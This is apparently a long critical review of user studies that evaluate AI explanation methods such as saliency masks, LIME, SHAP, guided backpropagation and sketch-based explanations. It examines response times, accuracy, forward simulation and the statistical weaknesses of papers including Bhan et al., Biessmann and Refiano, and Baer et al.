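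Bhan and colleagues shaded the words in each text blue according to CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or random scores, and every participant saw all four kinds. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the researchers set negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero to make the masks comparable. In Experiment 1, participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with no explanation of the colours and no request to hurry. In Experiments 2 and 3, participants chose between two film genres. The researchers told them to balance speed and accuracy and said that the colours might help.

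The times and accuracies in this table are published figures. The rates were calculated from them for this report, assuming that errors were equally common for both answers.

| | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, time | 10.52 s | 10.83 s | 10.74 s | 11.21 s |
| Experiment 1, correct | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Experiment 1, bits per second | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
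| Experiment 2, time | 9.13 s | 8.72 s | 8.74 s | 8.79 s |
| Experiment 2, correct | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Experiment 2, bits per second | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Experiment 3, time | 10.85 s | 11.25 s | 11.66 s | 12.28 s |
| Experiment 3, correct | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Experiment 3, bits per second | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.028 |

People were significantly faster with CLS-A than with random shading in Experiment 1, by 0.69 seconds per text, and in Experiment 3, by 1.43 seconds. In Experiment 2, no method was significantly faster than random shading, and the average time with CLS-A was slightly longer. Accuracy with CLS-A was between 0.9 and 2.9 percentage points higher than with random shading, but Bhan and colleagues report no comparable significance test for accuracy.

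After adjustment for factors such as text length and the participant's practice, LIME and SHAP also saved a significant amount of time in Experiments 1 and 3. But in Experiment 3, people were 3 points less accurate with SHAP than with random shading, and its information transfer rate was the lowest of the four, even though SHAP would count as a success on speed alone.

The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a method that sped participants up but not one that slowed them down. The paper's description of the method gives 50, 25 and 25 participants for the three experiments, but its results section gives 100, 50 and 50. The paper also switches the genres of Experiments 2 and 3, so it is unclear whether the null result came from horror and comedy or from action and drama.

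All the texts were coloured, so the experiment doesn't show whether shading helped compared with plain text. Random shading may distract people, and a method could beat it merely by being less distracting. This is a realistic possibility, because Schmidt and Biessmann's random words lowered the rate a little, and in Zafar and colleagues' experiment even real word highlights did worse than plain text. A fifth, unshaded condition would have settled the question.

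Bhan and colleagues also showed only texts that the model had classified correctly. The prediction therefore always matched the true label, so the trust coefficient would be 1 for every method, however strongly the shading influenced people. Shading that pulled people towards the model's answer could only improve their accuracy. If CLS-A had the same effect as COVAR seems to have had, people would have done worse on texts that the model got wrong.

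In Experiment 1, people answered faster when the model was more confident. Bhan and colleagues take this as evidence that confident predictions come with better explanations. A simpler reading is that a review full of praise is easy for both models and people to classify, whichever words are highlighted.

### Does a fast, correct answer show understanding?

Schmidt and Biessmann's measure is based on the premise that faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding. Two studies from 2025 partly test this premise, since they recorded both time and accuracy.

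In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict from a table of data whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation, shown as red and green highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text.

| Time taken | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
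|---|---|---|
| Under 2 s | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 s | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 s | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 s | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Response time made almost no difference to the accuracy of the first choice. For the final choice, the fastest answers were the most accurate, but this may not support the premise, because nobody can study a table of highlighted data in two seconds. There is also other evidence that people often didn't read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of them to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. They also answered faster in that situation, taking about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 tasks (73%), so simply accepting its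 suggestions would have produced about the same accuracy as the fast answers.

Highlighting made people take 1.9 times as long over the final choice as they did with no explanation. That extra time lowers the information transfer rate for highlighting, even if people spent it working out why the AI disagreed with them.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) set a task in which people could not rely on an AI's suggestion. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 participants to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Participants were right 53.0% of the time when the explanation was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation, but only 22.5% of the time when it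 was a saliency map, slightly below the chance level of 25%.

Towers and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between right and wrong answers for three of the four kinds of explanation, including the saliency map. For the fourth, a sentence describing the agent's next action, right answers took longer (p = 0.029, which would not be significant after correcting for four tests). Total time and accuracy had a correlation of 0.325 across participants, so slower people tended to do slightly better. Differences in time account for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

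The saliency maps also show a weakness of mutual information. For every goal, the answer participants chose most often was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, the most popular answer was that it wanted to eat dots. Mutual information rises with any regular link between answers and truth, including a consistent mistake. Under the formula for four options, someone who is wrong every time, with errors spread evenly, scores 0.415 bits per answer, about five times what people scored on the real-valued CGS-Mask questions. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy alongside the rate.

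In other tasks, slower answers can be more accurate. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that people judging whether a text came from an AI were right 56.4% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 47.8% when they were faster. The researchers did not test this difference for significance.

None of these studies refutes the premise directly. Hard questions take longer and produce more errors, while careful people take longer and make fewer, and the two effects can cancel when an experimenter pools all the answers. Schmidt and Biessmann randomly assigned who saw the same texts with highlights and who saw them without, so the gains in speed do come from the highlights. But it is still doubtful that faster answers show an understanding of the model. A worker who knows how the model weighs words and a worker who takes three yellow words as a hint will both answer quickly, and both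 will usually be right. An experimenter could tell them apart by showing them a sarcastic review that the model misclassifies and asking for both the true label and the model's prediction. The worker who understands the model could answer "negative" for the true label and "positive" for the prediction.

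## Recognising expressions from partly shown faces and brief glimpses

An experimenter can use a saliency mask to choose which pixels of a photograph people see, then measure how many they need to recognise it. Biessmann and Refiano (2019) did this with faces in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*. They assumed, as in Schmidt and Biessmann's text experiments, that quick and accurate answers indicate intuitive understanding. People did best with guided backpropagation, although other researchers had already found that its maps depend surprisingly little on what the model has learned.

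### Ten shares of a face

The test used five angry and five happy faces from a standard collection of facial expressions. Saliency maps of ordinary photographs often show little more than where the object is. Biessmann and Refiano wanted a task in which people had to recognise a pattern, not find an object. EmoPy, an open-source program for recognising emotions, supplied the model, and three methods each computed a real-valued mask for every face:

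- The gradient scores a pixel by how sensitive the prediction is to it.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.
- Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals.

The researchers ranked the pixels by score, showed the top 5% and hid the rest. They then showed the top 6%, 8%, 11%, 15%, 19%, 26%, 34%, 45% and 60%. Each share is roughly a third larger than the one before, in line with an old finding that people notice ratios more than absolute differences.

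This procedure reveals the same number of pixels for every method, so no method gains from highlighting a larger area. The arrangement of the pixels still matters, because a few hundred pixels look like a mouth if they lie along its edge but like noise if they are scattered over the face.

The 62 participants were Mechanical Turk workers. Each saw 300 images (ten faces, three methods and ten shares of the face shown) and clicked "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know" for each. The session was meant to last about ten minutes, or about two seconds per image. Faces and methods came in random order, but within each series the share shown always rose from 5% to 60%.

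### Accuracy and willingness to answer

Accuracy was consistently highest with guided backpropagation. It was lowest with the gradient and only slightly higher with LRP. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Above 45%, people recognised the expression reliably with any method.

People also said "I don't know" least often with guided backpropagation and most often with the gradient. When 6% to 15% of the pixels were visible, almost twice as many people chose an emotion with guided backpropagation as with the gradient.

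With the smallest shares of pixels visible, accuracy was as low as 20%, although tossing a coin would give 50%. "I don't know" must therefore have counted as a wrong answer, so a method could raise accuracy just by making people more willing to answer. With 6% of the pixels visible, people chose an emotion in 663 of 1,860 cases, or 36%. If all of these choices had been guesses, about 18% of all responses would have been correct, which is close to the lowest accuracy in the experiment.

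Guessing can't explain the whole result, because it can't raise accuracy above 50%, and accuracy rose far above that as more pixels appeared. But some of guided backpropagation's lead when few pixels were visible may reflect people's confidence more than their perception. Reporting accuracy only among people who chose an emotion would have helped separate the two.

Participants may also have relied on memory. Each participant saw every face in three series, one for each method, and each series ended with a picture that everyone recognised. By the second series, someone who remembered the face already knew the answer. The random order spread this advantage evenly across the methods, so the advantage probably made the differences between them look smaller.

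### Why response time rose and then fell

Response time was short at first, peaked when around 15% of the pixels were shown, and then fell. We would expect a steady fall if a larger share of the face makes the expression easier to recognise. Biessmann and Refiano offer a sensible explanation. With very few pixels, people saw that they had no chance and quickly gave up. They took longer when somewhat more pixels gave them something to puzzle over. Later, most had already given an answer and kept clicking it.

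A short response time can mean that the image is impossible to recognise, that it is easy, or that the participant has stopped looking. Psychologists call this kind of series an ascending method of limits. A known fault of the method is that people tend to repeat their previous answer.

The problem also affects comparisons between methods. Suppose giving up or repeating an answer takes 1 second and studying an image takes 2 seconds. With method A, people start studying the image at 8% and recognise the face at 11%. With method B, they start at 15% and recognise it at 19%.

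| Pixels visible | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 s (studying) | 1 s (giving up) |
| 15% | 1 s (repeating) | 2 s (studying) |

People responded more slowly with method A when 8% of the pixels were shown and faster at 15%, in both cases because they recognised the face earlier with A. The response times therefore add nothing to the answers, and Biessmann and Refiano sensibly treat accuracy as their main measure. Reporting the share of pixels at which each person first gave the right answer and stayed with it would have been more informative than reporting the times.

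### The model as a participant

Biessmann and Refiano also gave the partly hidden faces to the EmoPy model. It was most accurate with about 30% of the pixels visible, and did better then than on complete faces. No method was consistently best for the model, and the gradient, which helped people least, sometimes gave the highest accuracy. The researchers conclude that tests without people do not show which explanations are useful to people.

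EmoPy was a poor model for showing this, though it may be true. On the full set of 114 angry and happy faces, it was right about 59% of the time. Always answering "happiness" would have been right 61% of the time, because 69 of the faces were happy. If a model can hardly recognise an expression on a complete face, its accuracy on part of a face is weak evidence of which parts matter. Hiding pixels also produces pictures unlike those the model was trained on, which can make its answers erratic.

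With only 6% of the pixels shown, EmoPy was more accurate than the participants. This comparison is unfair to the participants, because they could answer "I don't know" while the model always output an emotion.

### Repeating the model's mistakes

On faces that EmoPy misclassified, people gave the same wrong answer as EmoPy more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. This happened when 6% to 19% of the pixels were visible, roughly the range in which guided backpropagation also raised accuracy most. Biessmann and Refiano see this as a harmful side effect of intuitive explanations, which lead people to copy a model's errors. They call the result a trend and report no significance test for it.

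Participants never saw EmoPy's prediction, so they could copy it only by picking up a hint from the visible pixels. And with only two emotions to choose from, any wrong answer about a misclassified face matches the model's answer, whatever caused it. More willingness to answer would be enough to produce the effect. In this invented example, people are right in 70% of the cases in which they choose an emotion, whichever method they see:

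| | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an emotion | 30% | 60% |
| Choose the right one | 21% | 42% |
| Choose the wrong one | 9% | 18% |

Guided backpropagation doubles both accuracy and agreement with the model's errors, even though nobody has copied the model. To test for copying, the researchers could have compared how often people answered wrongly on faces that EmoPy misclassified and on faces that it classified correctly. A hint from the model should make people wrong more often on the misclassified faces and less often on the others. The test would still have been weak, because EmoPy probably misclassified only about four of the ten faces.

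### Recognising the face without understanding the model

Someone who sees the curve of a smile can answer "happiness" without learning anything about EmoPy. The experiment had no control condition in which participants saw an equal share of pixels chosen without the model, so it can't show whether they learned anything about the model.

The objection is especially serious for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found that its map of a junco looked like an edge detector's output and did not change when the network's weights did. They also trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important.

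The earlier result was somewhat too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the network's early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still did not depend on the later layers, which is a serious fault because the last layer determines the prediction.

Several common variants of LRP had the same fault. With one of them, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same photograph. The gradient passed the check, but it was the method that helped Biessmann and Refiano's participants least.

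Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain how an untrained network can produce a recognisable map. A picture with only two pixels can be drawn as an arrow on a page, and suppose the arrow points east. Each neuron's weights form another arrow. In a random network these point in all directions, but a neuron responds only if its arrow is within 90 degrees of the picture's. With eight evenly spaced neurons, four might respond. Each also receives a random signal from the output:

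| Direction of the neuron's arrow | Signal |
|---|---|
| 22.5° north of east | +1 |
| 67.5° north of east | −1 |
| 22.5° south of east | −1 |
| 67.5° south of east | +1 |

The gradient multiplies each arrow by its signal and adds the results. Here the sum points due south, at right angles to the picture, so the two look nothing alike. Guided backpropagation drops the two negative signals and adds only the first and last arrows. The result points 22.5° south of east, which is already close to the picture. With many neurons, the errors to the north and south cancel, and the map becomes a copy of the picture even though the network has learned nothing.

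In Zheng and colleagues' bird example, the map from an untrained network resembled the whole photograph, while the map from a trained one lost the leaves and branches but kept the bird's outline. Training therefore changes the map, and guided backpropagation carries some information about the model. But the outline is what people need to recognise the object, and the network may rely on something else. Sixt and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this kind respond more to texture than to shape, so a cat with an elephant's texture may be classified as an elephant.

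Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, partly defend guided backpropagation. If a photograph contains a single central object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and their maps will look alike even if the method works. To avoid this, they built pictures of two objects in which only one determined the correct label. In one example, an espresso stood beside a baboon and the label was "espresso". Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects when the network was untrained, but only the espresso when it had been trained on the task.

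Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned, at least on pictures with a second object for the model to ignore. A picture of a single face has no such object. The result also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the maps of some models changed much more than those of others when the models' weights were randomised, and recommends checking every combination of model and method. Biessmann and Refiano report no such check for EmoPy.

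Two controls would have addressed the objection. One would have revealed the pixels that an edge detector scores highest, and the other would have applied guided backpropagation to a copy of EmoPy with random weights. If people recognised the expressions just as early with these masks, EmoPy's training would have contributed nothing. If they needed more pixels, the number of extra pixels would have measured the training's contribution. Using pairs of faces in which only one face determined the label, as in Yona and Greenfeld's pictures, would have made the test stricter.

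*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), a shorter account of the experiment, suggests how the researchers would probably reply. It cites the work of Adebayo and colleagues as an example of evaluation without people, but does not discuss edge detectors. It argues that interpretability is "inherently tied to a human observer" and that researchers should not rely only on tests without people. On this view, randomising the weights can show that a map depends on the model, but not that anyone can use it. The gradient, for example, passes the check but gives people little help.

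This is a fair defence of testing masks on people, but it does not answer the objection. The results leave little doubt that guided backpropagation helped people see the faces. Whether it also helped them understand EmoPy is in dispute, and EmoPy's performance makes that hard to believe. A correct mask for a model that barely recognises expressions should show the poor cues behind its decisions. If a mask reliably helps people recognise expressions that the model gets wrong, the help probably comes from the photograph.

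### A glimpse of a sketch

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) controlled how long people could look at a face instead of measuring how long they took to answer. Their method, also called SketchXplain, explains a prediction with a line drawing. A classifier predicts which facial muscles have moved, such as those that wrinkle the nose, and uses these movements to predict the expression. Grad-CAM then shows where each movement appears. The program extracts lines from the photograph, prioritises those in the important areas and adjusts a set of 24 strokes over 1,000 rounds.

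During most of these rounds, the program makes the sketch resemble both the photograph and the predicted label, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares pictures with words. If the classifier predicts "happy", the strokes shift towards a happy face. The sketch may therefore communicate the prediction well without showing how the classifier reached it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the drawing as a plausible rationalisation that goes beyond the original model.

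They compared six kinds of picture:

| Picture | What participants saw | Uses the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | The original face | No |
| Saliency | A Grad-CAM map without the face | Yes |
| Salient photo | The face with less important areas masked | Yes |
| Outline | Lines traced along the main facial features | No |
| CLIPasso | A sketch made to resemble the photo | No |
| SketchXplain | A sketch of the lines relevant to the prediction | Yes |

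Of 466 people recruited online, 176 passed a screening test in which they had to match photographs with expressions, recognise muscle movements and interpret the drawings. Each completed 72 trials. In every trial, participants saw a cross for one second, random lines for a tenth of a second, the picture for a fixed time, and then random lines again to clear the picture from memory. They then picked one of six expressions and up to three muscle movements, and could consult a table of the movements typical of each expression.

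The picture was visible for 33.3, 66.7, 100, 133.3 or 166.7 milliseconds. The longest time was set at 166.7 milliseconds because a pilot study with 80 people tested times up to 500 milliseconds and found no significant differences from 166.7 milliseconds onwards.

When people saw an image for 33.3 milliseconds, they named the classifier's predicted expression significantly more often with SketchXplain (p = 0.007) and with the outline (p < 0.0011) than with the photograph, probably because a photograph contains too much detail to take in so quickly. With more time, they did best with the photograph. They also did better with SketchXplain than with CLIPasso, although both used 24 strokes, so the choice of lines mattered.

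The saliency map was the worst of the six, and longer viewing did not help. People who saw it tended to answer "neutral" whatever the expression. Since a sixth of the faces were neutral, someone who always gave that answer would score 16.7%, the chance level. But the map appeared without the face, which is not how people normally use one. The salient photo, which is closer to Biessmann and Refiano's partly hidden faces, did better.

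When people had more than 33.3 milliseconds to look, SketchXplain gave higher recall for muscle movements than every other type of picture except the photograph. Its advantage over the outline was clear for the lower half of the face. The outline may have been too coarse there, since mouths looked similar in it for different expressions.

The success of the outline supports the objection to the earlier experiment. The outline traces the eyes, nose and mouth without using the classifier, so it can't explain the classifier's prediction. Yet at the shortest viewing time, people matched that prediction more often with the outline than with the photograph. They could match it by recognising the expression, since the classifier was right 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that their task differs from forward simulation, because they asked people which expression the picture conveyed,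 not what the classifier would predict. They also didn't test whether people could detect the classifier's errors.

### What a fixed viewing time gains

When participants decide how long to look at a picture, they can trade speed for accuracy, so the experimenter has to combine response times and accuracy. If everyone sees the picture for 100 milliseconds, cautious participants cannot look for longer, and accuracy alone measures how much people took in. Participants can take their time answering, so slow reading, a clumsy click or a distraction after the picture has gone does not count against the mask. The experimenter also has no long tail of response times to trim or transform.

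Biessmann and Refiano's participants always saw more of the same face at the next step, whereas Zhang and colleagues also varied the viewing time at random between trials, so an answer repeated out of habit could not be mistaken for fast recognition. Because everyone had to choose an expression, a mask could not raise accuracy merely by making people more willing to answer.

A screen that redraws 60 times a second can show a picture for 33.3 milliseconds, which is two frames, but the closest durations on a screen that redraws 75 times a second are 26.7 and 40 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the refresh rate of each participant's screen.

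Showing images briefly is also unsuitable for some tasks. A glimpse tests a first impression, while a doctor may study a scan for minutes, and Zhang and colleagues note that the differences between their pictures may shrink when people have time to think. They did not use brief glimpses in their study of skin lesions, because lay people would have needed a lot of training to recognise the warning signs. Faces suit the method because almost everyone is an expert at reading them, but for the same reason we can learn little about the model from good performance with faces.

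## Whether a more correct mask gives better understanding

Unlike the researchers who used faces, Baer and colleagues designed a task in which recognising things doesn't help, and controlled how correct each mask was. People predicted a classifier's answers best with fully correct masks and hardly better than chance when the masks were 70% or 55% correct. Even with fully correct masks, fewer than half of the participants got at least 16 of 20 predictions right.

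### A peak or a valley

Each participant saw curves with 200 time steps. Each curve began as a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a small random amount at every step. The researchers then added a 30-step peak (class A) or valley (class B) at a random place. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the added one by eye.

The researchers presented the classes as an AI's decisions, but there was no AI. With a real network, they could only have estimated a mask's correctness, using formulas whose results depend on their settings. Instead, they defined the classes by the added peak or valley, so they knew exactly what a correct mask should highlight.

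They started with a binary mask that had 1s on the 30 deciding steps. For the less correct masks, they shifted the 1s to the left or right. A 70% mask was shifted by 9 steps, so it covered 21 of the 30 deciding steps and 9 irrelevant ones beside them. To make each mask look like the output of a real saliency method, they then added noise to 30% of the time steps, smoothed the result and drew it as a heatmap over the curve. Apart from the shift, the heatmaps looked alike in all conditions.

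Even a fully correct mask showed only where the deciding feature was, not whether it was a peak or a valley. The feature's position was unrelated to the class, so people had to look at the curve under the mask to identify the class.

The 200 participants, recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree, and a third reported a technical background. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one level of mask correctness. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves shown with masks and saw the AI's answer after each one, then predicted 20 more with masks but no feedback. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and tests before they collected the data.

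### Accuracy at four levels of correctness

The intervals in this table follow from the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Correctness of the mask | Participants | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 62.3% to 75.7% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 57.5% to 67.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 50.7% to 58.1% | 13.1 points |
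| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 48.9% to 56.1% | 12.5 points |

Baer and colleagues ran two tests on each comparison. The first checked whether accuracy was significantly lower with the less correct masks. The second, a non-inferiority test, checked whether the data ruled out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra errors in 20 trials. The second test matters because a drop can be large without being statistically significant.

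| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 points | −22.2 to −7.0 | Lower |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 points | −24.0 to −9.0 | Lower |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 points | −14.2 to −1.9 | Lower |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to +3.2 | No drop found, and 10 points ruled out |

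The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive partly because scores varied more than expected. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but with fully correct masks it was 23.7. If the true difference is 6.6 points, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the mask make little difference. The data fit a simpler explanation equally well: accuracy fell steadily until it had almost reached chance. It dropped by similar amounts from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70%. At 70%, people were only 4.4 points better than guessing, so a further drop of 10 points would have put them below chance. The non-inferiority test was likely to rule out such a drop however useless the 55% masks were. An easier task, in which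 people still did fairly well with 70% masks, could show whether accuracy keeps falling as masks get worse.

### Fewer people succeeded

The averages don't show how much individual scores differed. With fully correct masks, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others stayed near chance. Someone guessing has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. None of the 98 people whose masks were 70% or 55% correct scored that high.

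The standard deviations support this. If everyone in a group had tossed a coin on each trial, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11.2 points, and the scores in the 70% and 55% groups varied only slightly more than that. Less correct masks therefore reduced the number of people who could do the task, rather than taking a few points off everyone's score.

The less correct masks still contained useful information. A 55% mask was shifted by 13 or 14 steps, and the middle of a 30-step peak is 15 steps from its edge, so the highlighted area barely included the middle. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have used many of these masks, but participants may have struggled to discover it. During training, only the group with fully correct masks rose reliably above chance, which it did by the seventh trial. Training everyone on fully correct masks and then testing them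 with shifted ones would separate learning the rule from applying it.

People may also learn something false from a shifted mask, since it highlights an irrelevant part of the curve. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that incorrect explanations can harm people's own understanding even after they stop working with the AI.

It is less clear why so many people failed with fully correct masks. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) offer a possible reason in *CoAX*, a study of how people use importance scores for tables of data. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's answers, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. They then built a small computer model of each strategy they heard and checked which one best fitted the answers of 335 other people.

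About 14% of those people were best described as answering at random. The others used several strategies when they saw scores that showed how much each attribute mattered but not which answer it favoured. In 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the data set, the best-fitting strategy ignored the scores. In another 3% to 7%, people seemed to look only at the scores and ignore the attributes. Similarly, in Baer and colleagues' study, 23 participants described the AI's rule purely in terms of the heatmap, without mentioning the curve.

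When the scores also showed which answer each attribute favoured, everyone who was not guessing appeared to add them up. Showing this direction made the task easier but nearly revealed the answer, because the sum of such scores closely follows the model's output. Baer and colleagues' masks did not show direction, so they avoided this problem but may have left more people confused.

### Predicting well and describing the wrong rule

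After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used. Two coders marked an answer as right if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the overall trend. Fourteen people with 100% masks answered correctly, compared with 17 with 85% masks, 4 with 70% masks and 2 with 55% masks.

For the 51 people with fully correct masks, the answers can be compared with test scores:

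| Test score | Right rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more out of 20 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| 15 or fewer | 2 | 22 | 4 |

Most people who described the rule correctly could also use it to predict, but 11 of the 23 good predictors described a wrong rule or none. The link between describing the rule and predicting well was weaker with 85% masks, where only 8 of the 17 people who described the right rule scored 16 or more.

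Some participants who predicted well may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. A person who writes that the line goes up in the coloured area could mean a peak or a trend, and the coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 answers. Other participants may have learned to associate a certain look in the highlighted area with class A without forming any idea of what the AI was doing, and researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the answers to one open question.

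Philosophers and psychologists have long separated the two abilities. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is the case. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the related point that a person can reproduce a process without understanding it. Forward simulation measures enabledness directly, but comprehension only by inference.

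In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, and half also saw saliency maps for those examples. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to.

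When people saw the maps, 83.9% of the features they listed were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without the maps. The rest were general properties such as the background or the lighting. People's accuracy in predicting the network's answers rose only from 55.1% to 60.7% with the maps (p = 0.045). Both scores are below the 71% that a person would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network had reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

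A stricter test would be counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal (2020) call it in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. People see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of the input. With the artificial curves, an experimenter could turn the peak into a valley and leave the overall trend alone. People who know the rule would expect the class to change, while people who think the trend determines the class would not. This would test whether people know the rule without requiring them to state it.

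### Ratings and luck

In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of participants who saw fully correct masks agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% of those who saw masks that were 70% correct and 37% of those who saw masks that were 55% correct. More than a third of the people in the last two groups therefore felt they understood the AI, although almost none of them could predict it.

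The researchers then checked whether people who gave higher ratings also predicted more accurately. With fully correct masks, the correlations between the five ratings and accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43. With less correct masks, most were near zero, although the correlation for helpfulness was 0.25 at 85% and 0.22 at 55%.

This result was almost inevitable for the 70% and 55% masks. If most people were guessing, roughly three-quarters or more of the variation in their scores was luck, which their ratings could not reflect. The 85% group is more informative because some of its members did predict well, yet their ratings barely reflected it. Even with fully correct masks, the ratings mainly distinguished good predictors from each other. Among people who scored below 80%, the ratings had almost no relation to accuracy, so those who had misunderstood the AI could not tell that they had.

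### Forward simulation with real models

With a real model and familiar inputs, forward simulation needs more safeguards. Hase and Bansal list four:

- The explained examples are different from the test examples, so that the explanations cannot give away the answers.
- People's accuracy with explanations is compared with their accuracy after seeing the same examples without them.
- The model is right and wrong equally often on the test examples, so that naming the true label does not help.
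- People must answer every question.

One study tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and income data with 32 students. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (p = 0.014) but had no clear effect on the reviews. An explanation based on similar examples raised accuracy on counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

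Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, applied similar safeguards to photographs, with 1,150 people recruited for the project. *Sparks of Explainability* reports the response times from this experiment. Participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without maps, and repeated the procedure twice. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out to the eye, computed without the model.

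In the first of three tasks, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the model was wrong on half of the photographs.

The researchers divided accuracy after training with maps by accuracy after training without them, and combined the three rounds into a utility score. A score above 1 means the maps helped. Asterisks mark significant improvements.

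| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy on the huskies and wolves from about 62% to 82%. People did not see the maps during the test, so they must have learned that the background mattered. No method helped on the foxes.

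Experiments like this take time to organise, although Colin and colleagues put the cost at only about $50 per method and task. Some researchers now replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can answer without using the explanations, much as a person may name the animal in a photograph and ignore the map.

### Why correctness scores did not predict usefulness

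Colin and colleagues also measured each method's correctness with a deletion score. They removed the pixels that a map rated highest and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. Methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Two other correctness formulas were no better at predicting usefulness.

The weak correlation doesn't necessarily contradict Baer and colleagues, who found that correctness matters. It could mean that people don't benefit from correctness, but the six methods also differ in other ways, such as how coarse or noisy their maps are, and these differences may outweigh a difference in correctness. The deletion score may also fail to measure correctness, since it is only an estimate based on the model's answers to photographs with missing pixels. In the experiment with curves, the masks differed only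 in position and the researchers knew which position was correct, so less correct masks must have caused the drop in accuracy.

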